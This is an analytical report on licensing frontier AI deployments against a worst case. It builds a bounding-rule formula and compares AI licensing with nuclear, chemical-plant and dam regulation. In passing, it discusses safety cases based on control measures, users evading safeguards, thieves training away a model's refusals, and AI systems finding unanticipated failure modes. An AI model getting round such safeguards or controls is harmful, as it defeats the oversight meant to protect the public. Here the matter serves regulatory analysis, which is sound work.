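# Setting the worst case when AI deployments are licensed

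## What does it mean to license an AI deployment against a worst case?

A licence is an authority's permission, which a developer must have before deploying an AI system. The authority can refuse, limit or withdraw it. Deploying a system means making it available to the public, to selected customers or to the developer's own staff. The systems at issue are mostly frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Such a model can write software or summarise research, and it may also help someone break into a computer network. Because the authority decides before deployment, it has little or no record of harm to go by. It has to settle on a worst case, the most harmful scenario its analysis considers, and judge whether society could tolerate it.

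Airlines, power stations, drug makers and banks already work under licences. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early case for licensing AI, points out that under all these regimes a company gets permission before it starts a dangerous activity, reports to the government regularly, and follows rules that make the activity safer.

Other kinds of regulation leave the decision to release a model with its developer. A disclosure duty requires the developer to report facts about the model, such as test results or accidents. An audit has an outsider check the developer's work against a standard. Liability lets people who are harmed sue afterwards. Members of Congress have proposed all three, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports and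 independent audits, and the CLAIM Act would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents. Under such rules, a company can release a model first and be held responsible later. That is weaker protection when the damage could be irreversible or exceed what the company can pay, and those are the harms for which people propose licences.

Even early advocates of licensing wanted it to be narrow. Anderljung and colleagues thought it justified only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and they warned that applying it to the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They also worried that early rules would be based on a poor understanding of the technology and become hard to change, and that regulation would strengthen the companies already in the market.

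In June 2026, the US Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, which removed them from public access. Since then, federal officials have in effect decided which frontier models the public may use. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, an advocacy think tank, calls this licensing in all but name. Bills before Congress would write prior review into law, with varying force. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would require anyone deploying a large model to take part in a federal testing programme, though the text does not require the model to pass. A draft from Senator Sanders's office would halt the building of AI data centres until the law makes the government "review and approve" AI products before release. In December 2026, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their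 sights on preventing AI's worst harms* found no clear consensus in Congress on which ideas could become law.

### Licences to develop and licences to deploy

An authority could require a developer to get permission before training a model or before releasing one. Anderljung and colleagues compare the licence to deploy with drug regulation, under which a company may sell a drug only after proper testing. The licence to develop is rarer. They give the examples of experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate in the United States even for test flights, and dangerous pathogens, whose holders must register with the government and submit to inspections.

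They argue for adding a licence to develop because a model can do harm before its release. Someone may steal it. The developer may use it internally, or may never plan to release it and only sell what it produces. The Senate bill defines deployment as giving access to a system "outside the custody of the developer", so a company could run a model on its own research and its own networks for months without triggering the ban on deployment. In this report, deployment includes internal use, so a licence to deploy covers much of the risk before release. It doesn't cover theft during training, or what a model does while its developer is training and testing it.

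A licensing decision can also have more than two outcomes, and Anderljung and colleagues sketch a scheme with four. The developer may release a model without extra restrictions if the assessment shows no severe risk even if the model is later enhanced. If the assessment is inconclusive, release comes with close monitoring for a period such as twelve months. A model with both dangerous and safe uses needs guardrails, such as identity checks on customers. The developer withholds a model if nobody can reduce its severe risks with enough confidence.

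### The bounding rule and its three premises

No authority can examine every use that people will make of a general-purpose model. Under a bounding rule, an idea from nuclear licensing, the authority instead examines the largest foreseeable case and approves the system if that case is acceptable, on the ground that all lesser cases are then acceptable too.

The rule is easier to inspect when written as a formula. Let $h(c, s, e)$ be the harm that a system does, where

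- $c$ is its capability, or what it is able to do;
- $s$ is the scale of its use, such as the number of requests a year;
- $e$ is its surroundings: everything outside the licensed system that affects the harm, including tools, other AI systems, attackers, defences, laws and users.

Safeguards such as refusals, misuse filters and access limits belong to the licensed system, so $h$ already reflects whatever they achieve. Write $c_{\max}$ and $s_{\max}$ for the largest foreseeable capability and scale, $e_0$ for the surroundings on the day of the decision, and $H$ for the harm that the authority will tolerate. The authority grants the licence if

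$$h(c_{\max}, s_{\max}, e_0) \le H.$$

This check covers a single point. The authority wants to know that harm will stay within $H$ at every moment $t$ of the licence, whatever the capability, scale and surroundings are by then, that is, $h(c_t, s_t, e_t) \le H$. Drawing that conclusion from the check requires three premises.

1. The bound is really an upper limit: $c_t \le c_{\max}$ and $s_t \le s_{\max}$ for as long as the licence runs.
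2. The bound covers every lesser case: if $c \le c_{\max}$ and $s \le s_{\max}$, then $h(c, s, e_0) \le h(c_{\max}, s_{\max}, e_0)$.
3. The surroundings stay as they were when the authority set the bound: $e_t = e_0$.

With all three in place,

$$h(c_t, s_t, e_t) = h(c_t, s_t, e_0) \le h(c_{\max}, s_{\max}, e_0) \le H.$$

The equality holds because the surroundings have not changed. The next step holds because the system has stayed under the bound and the bound covers everything beneath it. The last step is the check the authority made. If any of these premises fails, the system may still be safe, but the check no longer shows that it is.

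For a model that already exists, Premise 1 is partly a question of measurement. But $c_{\max}$ must also allow for what people will get out of the model later, with better prompts, better tools or further training.

Premise 2 is not obviously true. Harm from deliberate misuse tends to rise with capability, but harm from blunders can fall. For example, a weak coding agent may wipe a database that a stronger one would leave alone. In that case, the most harmful level of capability may be below the maximum. Capability also covers separate skills, such as biology, hacking and persuasion, so $c_{\max}$ is a list of ceilings, and a model can be under most of them and over one.

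Premise 3 can be relaxed slightly, because the conclusion still holds if changes in the surroundings leave harm the same or lower it. Anderljung and colleagues give two reasons why harm might fall: society's defences may improve, and a dangerous capability adds less risk once people can get the same help elsewhere. The conclusion can fail when a change increases harm, such as when a new tool makes an old model more useful to attackers. Whether such a tool breaks premise 1 or premise 3 depends on what the licence counts as part of the system. If the developer releases the tool, the system's capability has increased, but if someone unconnected to the developer publishes it, the surroundings have changed. The harm is the same either way, so a licence that tracks only the system or only its surroundings will miss some of these changes.

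The formula takes $H$ as given, and published illustrations of it differ enormously. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) counts a risk as unacceptable if an event that kills at least 1,000 people has a probability of one in ten million or more per year. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) mentions 0.1% over the whole period of deployment as a possible threshold for a catastrophe, meaning something like thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. For a one-year licence, the second figure is ten thousand times the first. Neither paper recommends its figure, but the gap shows how much the licensing decision depends on the choice of $H$, even before anyone has tested a model. *Safety Cases* adds that the tolerated probability should fall as the catastrophe gets worse, which would make $H$ a set of limits for different severities instead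 of a single number.

Most disputes about worst-case licensing concern one of the three premises. Some are about the upper limit, including how well a model's capability can be measured, whether its size is a good stand-in for capability, and whether capability can jump suddenly. Others are about which scenarios the bound has to cover, or about when an authority must repeat its analysis because the surroundings have changed.

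### One model, a model with updates, or a class of models

The meaning of $c_{\max}$ depends on what the licence covers.

The first case is a fixed model, whose weights (the numbers set by training) never change. Its $c_{\max}$ is the most that anyone could get it to do during the licence. Testers are estimating a property of a model that already exists and that they can test directly, though they may underestimate it because users collectively have far more time than they do.

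Developers usually keep updating their products, though, and a licence may cover a model together with its later updates. $c_{\max}$ then has to bound versions that nobody has trained yet. An authority can treat it as a forecast, which may be wrong, or as a condition, so that the permission lapses when a new version exceeds it. Buhl and colleagues illustrate the second approach with a sketch that allows in advance for the gains expected from a year of better prompting and surrounding software, and for a set amount of additional training. Once the model has used up that allowance, the developer must make its case again. The condition works only if someone measures each version before customers get it. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want outside reviewers to be able to assess proposed changes quickly, before the developer makes them.

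A licence for a class covers any system that fits a description, for example every model trained with less than a given amount of computation. The authority may have nothing to test, because most members of the class do not exist when it sets the bound. The claim that $c_{\max}$ is an upper limit must then hold for a whole technology, including techniques not yet invented. The Senate bill comes close to approving a class, though it does not use the term. Its duties apply only to systems trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, so it requires no federal evaluation of any other system before deployment. Harm can also add up across a class. If ten systems each do harm just within $H$, their combined harm may be nearly ten times $H$, unless $s_{\max}$ counts the use of all of them.

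### Safety cases

Somebody has to argue that the premises hold, usually in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Typically the developer writes it, a reviewer examines it, and the authority decides, though a regulator may both review and decide. The system is presumed unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. Buhl and colleagues trace the practice to industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport. Safety there used to mean following design rules, but accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made people doubt that companies following the rules had considered the safety of the whole system.

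A safety case has four parts, and a bounding rule corresponds fairly well to them. The objectives state the harm $H$ that must not occur. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument is valid, including $s_{\max}$ and $e_0$. The arguments and the evidence have to establish $c_{\max}$ and connect it to harm.

Clymer and colleagues distinguish four kinds of safety argument: that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy enough not to, and that credible AI advisers vouch for it. A bounding rule suits inability arguments best, because inability is a claim about a maximum. The rule also works for control, since the developer must show that the safeguards would hold against the most capable attempt to get round them. It is harder to apply to trustworthiness. A developer who relies on trustworthiness has conceded that the system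 could do the harm and is arguing about how it will behave, for which there is no obvious largest case to examine. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move from inability towards the later arguments in this list as models grow more powerful. If they are right, a simple bounding rule will fit fewer of the models that most need a licence.

Critics of safety cases say that an adequate one is very hard to write or review and that a poor one gives false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that the method has little empirical support, though most practitioners believe it works. As a remedy, Clymer and colleagues propose that the authority review a "risk case" alongside the safety case, in effect putting the system on trial.

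### An invented example

A hypothetical application illustrates the formula. A developer asks for a 12-month licence for a coding agent, a language model inside software that lets it write programs, run them and use the internet. The agent is hosted, meaning it runs on servers the developer controls, so customers never hold the weights and the developer can filter requests or switch the service off. The developer expects one billion requests over the year and accepts that figure as a cap. Before applying, it ran the agent 10,000 times on tasks like those customers will set. No run produced a harmful result, such as the agent breaking into a computer without permission.

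The most reliable quantity in the formula is $s_{\max}$, which is one billion and which the developer can enforce. The surroundings $e_0$ are the internet on the day of the decision, including its attackers, defences and other agents. The 10,000 clean runs seem like strong evidence.

Suppose each request has the same small chance $p$ of a harmful result, independently of the others. The chance of seeing none in 10,000 runs is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$, which stays above 5% for any $p$ up to about 0.0003. So the tests cannot exclude, at the usual 95% confidence, a rate of three in ten thousand, or about 300,000 harmful results over a billion requests. If the rate were one in a million, the developer would have a 99% chance of seeing no harmful results in testing and could then expect about 1,000 in the year. Clymer and colleagues make the general point that some inputs that cause catastrophic misbehavior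 are too rare to turn up in testing but common enough to turn up in use.

The calculation also favours the developer because it assumes that customers behave like testers. Clymer and colleagues warn that users may together put far more effort into getting round the safeguards than the evaluators did. The runs also provide little evidence about $c_{\max}$, because they measure how often the agent did harm on ordinary tasks. An agent that never broke into a computer while fixing customers' code may still be able to do so if someone tries to make it. If the developer replaces the model every month, then by the second month the 10,000 runs will describe a system that no customer is using.

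## How do older industries set the worst case?

When US officials licensed nuclear reactors in the 1950s, they had almost no accident record, so they judged each reactor by the worst accident they found believable. Regulators of chemical plants and dams have also set worst cases. The rule for chemical plants is the best justified, because a tank cannot release more than it holds. The worst cases set under the nuclear and dam rules can no longer be considered upper limits.

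### The maximum credible accident

In the 1950s, a company that wanted to build a reactor sent a hazards report to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The report had to describe the "maximum credible accident". Parillo (2019), in *Petition for Rule Making Accident Dose Criteria*, defines this as the accident that would expose the surrounding public to at least as much radiation as any other that seems credible during the plant's lifetime. (Parillo is an engineer at the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or NRC, and was asking it to change its dose limits.)

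Applicants generally assumed that much of the reactor core melted and released radioactive material into the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. They also assumed that the containment stayed intact and leaked only as much as its design allowed. They used that leakage to calculate the dose to people nearby.

Their answers varied widely. In 1959 the AEC's director of licensing attributed this partly to differences between reactors, but more to the "different engineering judgments" that analysts could make. The AEC responded in 1962 with a siting rule, 10 CFR Part 100, and a technical report, TID-14844, which contained a sample calculation. The AEC had included the calculation in the draft rule but removed it after commenters objected that it made the guides too inflexible.

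The siting calculation still stands in eCFR's *Determination of exclusion area, low population zone, and population center distance*, the online text of the regulation as of July 2026. It works like this:

1. Assume a release of fission products, the radioactive remains of split atoms, from the core.
2. Work out how much would leak from the containment and how the site's weather would spread it.
3. Draw an exclusion area so large that a person on its boundary for the first two hours would receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid. (A rem is a unit of radiation dose that allows for biological damage.)
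4. Draw a low population zone, applying the same limits to a person who stays on its outer boundary while the whole radioactive cloud passes. The nearest population centre must be at least one and a third times as far from the reactor as that boundary.

The 25 rem limit corresponds to $H$, the tolerated harm. According to Parillo, it matched the once-in-a-lifetime emergency dose for radiation workers. The AEC did not derive it from how much radiation the public should accept. A footnote in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of exclusion area, low population zone, and population center distance* (2012) describes it as a reference value for evaluating sites, not an acceptable emergency dose for the public. Parillo calls the thyroid figure somewhat arbitrary, since the standards of the time pointed to 150 rem. He adds that the AEC's method did not conflict with siting decisions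 it had already made. An AI authority could likewise set $H$ just above the risk of the models already on sale.

The AEC also conceded in the final rule that accidents worse than those "commonly postulated as representing an upper limit are conceivable, although highly improbable". Partly for that reason, it required a distance from population centres, as a backstop in case premise 1 (the bound is really an upper limit) was false.

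### Larger reactors and doubts about containment

Everyone knew that the consequences of a reactor accident would be far worse if the containment failed. In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that if a reactor suddenly lost its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed, the accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts that Brookhaven's mid-1960s update found worse results, simply because reactors had grown and produced more fission products. The AEC did not publish the update.

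As long as the containment could be trusted, such figures did not affect licensing. That changed in 1966, when experts reviewed applications for large reactors at Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York. They realised that a molten core of that size might melt through the reactor vessel and breach the containment. The siting calculation had treated core melting and containment failure as independent, but in a large enough reactor a melting core could cause the containment to fail. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later recalled that until then experts had thought even the worst accident would have zero consequences. Now they had to argue that a severe accident was possible but very unlikely.

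Some of the AEC's advisers wanted stronger containments. General Electric, which sold reactors, wanted to make the emergency cooling so reliable that designers could assume it would prevent major damage to the core. The AEC refused to relax its containment requirements in exchange for better cooling. Still, a task force it had set up endorsed the industry's view that sufficiently reliable cooling would make a meltdown not credible, and the AEC moved its safety research from molten cores to tests of emergency cooling. Its 1965 draft of the design criteria required a containment that would survive even a complete failure of the emergency cooling, but the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin".

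Licensing therefore came to depend on design basis accidents. The NRC's *No Undue Risk*, a history of reactor regulation, defines a design basis accident as one that a plant must be able to withstand without losing the safety systems that protect the public. An accident beyond the design basis is possible, but designers do not fully provide for it because they judge it too unlikely. The AEC had in effect kept the meltdown out of the worst case by relying on emergency cooling. By the early 1970s, some tests and computer models at the AEC's own laboratories suggested that this cooling might not always work, though experts disputed the data.

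### Farmer's curve

F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, thought it arbitrary to regulate by design basis accidents. In 1967 he proposed analysing a whole range of accidents, each with its own probability and consequences.

His point is easier to see in symbols. Let $p_i$ be the yearly probability of accident $i$ and $R_i$ the radioactive release it would cause. Judging a plant by its maximum credible accident amounts to requiring

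$$R_i \le R_0 \quad \text{for every accident with } p_i \ge p_0,$$

where $p_0$ is the probability below which an accident no longer counts as credible. Usually nobody states $p_0$. An accident just above it must meet the limit in full, while one just below it can be of any size.

Farmer replaced this cutoff with a curve. Each accident had to satisfy $p_i \le F(R_i)$, where the permitted probability $F$ falls as the release grows. If the curve kept $p \times R$ constant, an accident ten times as large would have to be ten times as rare. Farmer believed that people mind one large accident more than many small ones, so he made the curve stricter for large releases. With $F(R) = k/R^{1.5}$, for example, an accident ten times as large would have to be about 32 times as rare.

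The probabilities were hard to estimate. Wellock describes a dispute over how likely a reactor's emergency shutdown system was to fail when needed. General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion. The AEC's staff put them at about one in 1,000, and Stephen Hanauer, one of the AEC's technical advisers, called General Electric's figure "nonsense".

One reason such estimates can be far too low is that they assume backup systems fail independently. If two systems each fail once in 1,000 times, this assumption implies that both will fail together once in a million. But a shared manufacturing defect or an electrical fire can disable both at once, and a shared defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. The consultant E. P. Epler, who allowed for such common causes, reckoned that a typical reactor has about one disturbance a year that requires a shutdown,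 so with a failure rate of one in 1,000, a country with 1,000 reactors could expect one failed shutdown a year.

The staff settled on an informal goal of one in ten million a year for any single type of major accident, but nobody could verify that a reactor met it. By the arithmetic used earlier for the coding agent, 95% confidence would take 30 million reactor-years without such an accident, or 30,000 years for 1,000 reactors. Farmer's curve removes the arbitrary cutoff, but an authority that adopts it has to trust probabilities that come mostly from models.

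### Three Mile Island

AEC staff had judged the worst credible accident to be the sudden break of a large coolant pipe, and this became the main scenario that safety systems had to handle. According to the NRC's history, the approach appealed to engineers at the time because they lacked the data and computing power to estimate how likely an accident was. They instead assumed that it would happen and designed for the most pessimistic outcome. Plants built this way tended to have generous safety margins, provided that the engineers had thought of the right accidents.

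General Electric argued in the 1960s that the AEC's scenarios overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious accidents. In 1975 the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated accident probabilities with fault trees, diagrams that trace an unwanted event back to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. Analysts can then compute the probability of the event from the probabilities of the failures. The study concluded that smaller leaks, human error and natural catastrophes (the cause of the 2011 Fukushima accident) together contributed more to the overall risk than the large pipe break. Critics attacked its claim that nuclear power was safer than other technologies, and in 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the summary that made the comparison. The dispute drew attention away from the study's findings about small accidents.

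In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and coolant escaped. The operators, in a noisy and crowded control room, misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and more than half of the core melted.

This was a failure of premise 2, that the bound covers every lesser case. Regulators had expected a plant that could survive the largest break to survive smaller ones too. But a large break triggers the automatic systems almost at once and leaves the operators little to decide, while a small leak develops slowly and produces confusing signals, so people have time to make it worse.

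However, premise 2 still held as measured by radiation outside the plant. Hydrogen ignited inside the containment, which stayed intact and let only a negligible amount of radiation escape. In 1986, fallout from Chernobyl, some 5,000 miles away, produced radiation levels at the site three times as high as those measured there in 1979. So the lesser accident wrecked the reactor without causing the public harm that the siting rule was meant to limit. Most of the protection came from the containment, a separate barrier that did not depend on the operators or the emergency cooling.

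Afterwards the NRC kept design basis accidents as the foundation of its rules and added risk assessment to find the accidents they missed. Its newest licensing framework, Part 53, combines the two. Applicants must keep doses from design basis accidents within 25 rem and use risk metrics for other events, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). Part 53 is optional, according to Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework*. A separate NRC proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would define events within and beyond the design basis and sort them by numerical thresholds, which would put a figure on the cutoff that Farmer found arbitrary. The proposal responds to a presidential order to focus on "credible, realistic risks".

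### Chemical plants and the largest vessel

The US Environmental Protection Agency's rule on worst-case releases (40 CFR 68.22 and 68.25) starts from something an inspector can count. A plant that stores a toxic gas takes the largest quantity it holds in a single vessel and assumes that all of it escapes within a short time fixed by the rule. It also assumes a low wind speed, because slow air dilutes the gas less and dangerous concentrations reach further. With vessels holding quantities $q_1, q_2, \dots, q_n$ and a fixed release time $T$, the release rate is

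$$\frac{\max(q_1, \dots, q_n)}{T}.$$

The plant then calculates how far from the vessel the gas would remain dangerous.

A hypothetical plant has chlorine tanks of 20, 50 and 80 tonnes, so its worst case is the loss of 80 tonnes. If the owner replaces the largest tank with two of 40 tonnes, the worst case falls to 50 tonnes, although the site holds as much chlorine as before. The rule gives owners a reason to store less in any one tank, and nobody has to estimate the probability of a leak.

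Premise 1 holds here because of physics. Nobody, however clever, can get 90 tonnes out of an 80-tonne tank. Premise 2 nearly holds, because a smaller release does not reach as far when the substance, weather and release time are fixed. But a smaller vessel may be nearer the fence or under higher pressure, so its contents could reach further into the neighbourhood. The rule therefore requires plants to consider such vessels as well.

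The bound still assumes that only one vessel fails, although an explosion or an earthquake could break several. An error matters less here than in licensing, because the result helps determine what the owner must do to prevent and prepare for accidents, not whether the plant may operate.

### Dams and the largest possible storm

A dam can fail if more water arrives than its spillway, the channel for excess water, can carry away. Engineers have long designed important dams for the probable maximum precipitation, traditionally defined as the greatest depth of rain physically possible over a given area in a given time. In the United States, formal safety procedures for dams came late. Behrens and Özcan point out in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that guidelines for federally owned dams followed a series of major failures in the 1970s, including that of the Teton Dam in 1976.

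Nobody can look up the greatest possible storm as one can read the capacity of a tank. Meteorologists have usually taken the severest storms on record and scaled them up to the most moisture that the air could have held:

$$P_{\max} = P_{\text{observed}} \times \frac{w_{\max}}{w_{\text{observed}}},$$

where $P$ is the depth of rain and $w$ the water vapour in the air above. Suppose that a storm dropped 300 mm when the air held 60% of the maximum. The scaled figure is 500 mm. They then move such storms on paper to the area that drains into the dam and take the largest result.

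This estimate depends on which storms happened to occur while people were measuring. A more efficient storm tomorrow would raise it, so it isn't a physical limit. $w_{\max}$ also changes, because warmer air can hold more water vapour. Premise 1 and premise 3, that the surroundings stay as they were, are therefore both doubtful for this rule.

In 2024 the US National Academies recommended redefining probable maximum precipitation as a depth of rain with an extremely low probability of being exceeded in any year during a stated climate period. This definition does not rule out a larger storm, and because the period is stated, a dam owner can tell when the estimate is out of date.

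It also means somebody has to choose the probability. If the yearly chance of exceeding the design storm is $p$, the chance of exceeding it at least once in $n$ years is $1-(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is one in 100,000 (an invented value) and the dam stands for a century, that chance is about 0.1%. Whether 0.1% is acceptable depends on how many people live downstream. Engineers could avoid that question when they assumed a physical maximum. Dam engineers now also face Farmer's problem, because estimates of such rare storms from a short record are uncertain.

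### When a bounding rule works

A bounding rule has worked best where someone can count the hazardous quantity and physics limits it. A larger quantity must also cause more harm, or the authority must check the exceptions separately, as happens under the chemical rule with small vessels near the fence. The calculation must use pessimistic values for conditions outside the operator's control, such as the weather. Any barrier the calculation relies on must also be able to survive the accident, as the reactors of 1966 showed.

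US nuclear regulators are now returning to a bounding rule for reactors that nearly meet these conditions. *Proposed 10 CFR Part 57* (Dickson, Balazik and Kennedy, 2026) presents a draft licensing route for very small reactors and others with similar risks. A reactor qualifies if it contains no more than 10 metric tons of uranium, thorium and plutonium, and if the dose in publicly accessible areas stays within 1 rem across a broad range of design basis accidents. The applicant can calculate the dose from either a maximum hypothetical accident or a maximum credible one. According to *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, the hypothetical version allows a conservative bounding analysis, while the credible version leaves out physically unrealistic or excessively conservative assumptions.

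The cap on fuel sets the worst case for these reactors, roughly as the size of the largest tank does for a chemical plant. It lets the NRC screen designs without analysing severe accidents in detail. But the agency has asked the public whether a test of how the reactor performs should replace the cap, which suggests it is unsure whether the mass of fuel is a good enough stand-in for danger.

### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

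Many proposals for governing AI borrow from nuclear regulation. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that do so and found those on domestic safety regulation fairly optimistic. Several recommend setting acceptable levels of risk in advance, and one, by Wasil and co-authors, would make developers prove that they stay below those levels.

Behrens and Özcan point to the nuclear industry, where the government defines the acceptable risk and the operator has to show that its plant meets it. They cite US limits of one in 10,000 per reactor-year for damage to the core and one in a million for a large radioactive release. AI developers, by contrast, have mostly set loosely defined thresholds for themselves. Behrens and Özcan argue that governments should change this before a disaster happens, instead of waiting for one as they did with dams.

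The history of reactors also supports the comparison, because an AI authority is in much the same position as nuclear regulators in the 1960s. They had little operating data and could not calculate probabilities, yet they still had to decide. Pessimistic assumptions and independent barriers were a reasonable response, and the containment at Three Mile Island proved useful even though the analysis had concentrated on a different accident.

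Critics reply that AI and nuclear technology are too different. Hatz lists their main points: AI is software and hard to monitor, it changes very fast, private companies dominate it, and there is no agreement about its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. AI is also a general-purpose technology, with a much wider range of uses than a nuclear weapon. And releasing a model's weights for anyone to copy has no direct nuclear parallel.

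Hatz answers that an analogy can be useful without close similarity. It can provide concepts or show which approaches failed, and we also learn something by finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but copying a nuclear licensing rule is justified only if AI shares the features that made the rule work.

The critics have the stronger case here. Engineers can calculate how much radioactive material a reactor contains because it holds a known amount of fuel. Nobody can measure a model's capability in the same way, so the closest equivalent to the 10-ton cap for AI is a limit on scale, such as the number of requests a developer will serve. People who misuse a model will also look for ways around its safeguards, whereas reactor accidents do not adapt to safety systems. The NRC treats sabotage as a security matter, separate from reactor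 safety, but an authority licensing AI has to consider security and safety together.

A popular AI model handles more requests in a day than a reactor has emergency shutdowns in its lifetime, so its developer can measure common failures quickly. But the developer may replace the model within months, whereas the NRC could draw on decades of data from similar plants.

One part of the siting rule does carry over well to AI. If several reactors on a site are independent, so that an accident in one would not start an accident in another, the applicant can assess each separately. If they are interconnected, the applicant must start by assuming that all of them release their radioactive material at once, and must justify any smaller estimate. Copies of an AI model have the same weights and therefore the same flaws, and an attack that works on one will probably work on the others. An authority could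 require the developer to start by assuming that all the copies fail together.

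## Which scenarios for an AI system count as foreseeable?

A worst case for AI rests on several assumptions, including whether all copies of a model fail together. None has a natural maximum like the capacity of a tank. Someone can always describe a worse scenario than the one an authority writes down, so the authority has to decide which scenarios a developer will be held responsible for.

### What a scenario consists of

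A scenario answers six questions:

- What can the model do, once users have found better ways to prompt it and better software to run it in?
- Which tools and permissions does it have? An agent that can only suggest code does less damage than one that can install it.
- How many copies run at once, and would they all make the same mistake?
- Who is using it? It might be an ordinary customer, a criminal with an account, the developer's own staff, or a thief with a copy of the weights.
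- Which safeguards fail?
- What can it reach? It might be a test computer, a customer's live website or a hospital network.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a systematic way to look for the scenarios that matter. Assessors start from a system's capabilities, its knowledge and the actions its environment allows, then trace how each could lead to harm in society. The method cannot guarantee a complete list because, as they point out, an AI system may itself discover and exploit a way of failing that its designers never anticipated, which ordinary hardware does not do.

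The answers also depend on each other, because changing who uses the model tends to change its tools, safeguards and reach. Someone who steals the weights can train away the model's refusals and run it without the developer's filters or cap on requests. When the users are the developer's own staff, the model may have more permissions and less outside scrutiny. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) warns that companies may run their most advanced systems internally for long periods, with expanded permissions and out of regulators' sight.

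### The coding agent under harsher assumptions

The invented coding agent, which handles one billion requests a year, shows how much these choices matter. Suppose further testing puts the rate of harmful results at one in a million requests, or about 1,000 a year, and each costs its victims $10,000 on average. The expected damage is then $10 million a year, so the agent passes easily if the authority tolerates $100 million a year.

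The table makes the six answers harsher. The multipliers are invented, and multiplying them together is a simplification.

| Choice | Harsher assumption | Damage multiplied by | Damage if only this changes | Damage with all rows so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Users get far more out of the agent than testers did | 5 | $50 million | $50 million |
| Tools | It can change live systems, not just test copies | 4 | $40 million | $200 million |
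| Copies | Thousands repeat a mistake before anyone notices | 3 | $30 million | $600 million |
| Users | Criminals open accounts | 6 | $60 million | $3.6 billion |
| Safeguards | The misuse filter fails for a month | 5 | $50 million | $18 billion |
| Reach | It can get into hospital and utility networks | 8 | $80 million | $144 billion |

The authority would still license the agent after any single change, but would refuse it after any two, because even the two smallest multipliers give $3 \times 4 = 12$, which raises the damage to $120 million. With all six at their worst, the damage is 14,400 times the original figure. The authority would then refuse even an agent that did only $10,000 of damage in a normal year, since 14,400 times $10,000 is $144 million. It would refuse almost every system, and its analysis would no longer help it distinguish dangerous systems from fairly safe ones.

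A sensible approach is to keep the extreme combinations that one event could bring about and drop those that need several unrelated events. A single theft, for example, could put the agent in criminal hands and remove its safeguards on the same day. If each of the six harsher assumptions had a one in ten chance of coming true during the year, independently of the rest, all six would coincide once in a million years. Dropping every extreme combination on that basis would repeat the mistake reactor engineers made when they assumed that backup systems fail independently.

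The authority must also decide which consequences to count. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) shows that choices that look routine can exclude serious harms. Counting only harm within 12 months would fit business planning cycles, but it would exclude harm from a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. Counting only direct effects would include attacks by malicious users but exclude job losses caused by AI. An authority may also want to count only the harm that a model adds to what would have happened anyway. If that baseline includes the models that competitors will probably release, each company can use its competitors' recklessness to excuse its own.

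### A legal duty to analyse the worst case

The United States once required federal agencies to analyse worst cases, but later dropped the requirement. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, an agency planning a major action that would significantly affect the environment must first publish an environmental impact statement. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), which oversaw these statements, added a rule for cases where an agency could not find out something important about possible harm because the research would cost too much or nobody knew how to do it. If the agency went ahead anyway, it had to include a "worst case analysis" and indicate how probable that case was. The rule was apparently meant to stop agencies from treating unknown harms as zero.

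CEQ (1985) proposed dropping the rule that required worst case analysis, and reported complaints that the inquiry had no limit because anyone could make a worst case worse by adding another variable. Paul Slovic, who studies how people perceive risk, had told CEQ that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis". An appeals court had also ordered the Bureau of Land Management to write such an analysis on the assumption that its herbicides caused cancer. The bureau maintained that no credible data linked them to cancer at any dose, so the analysis would be guesswork.

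In draft guidance in 1983, CEQ suggested that the duty should apply only above some initial level of likelihood. Critics objected that this would weaken the analysis of unlikely disasters, and CEQ withdrew it. In the final rule, CEQ (1986) told agencies to evaluate "reasonably foreseeable" effects. An improbable catastrophe could count as foreseeable as long as the analysis rested on credible scientific evidence, not "pure conjecture", and stayed within what courts call the rule of reason.

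The wording suggests a threshold of evidence, although Weiss reads it as a probability threshold in *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements*. Unlikely catastrophes still counted if science supported them, and agencies no longer had to state how likely an effect was.

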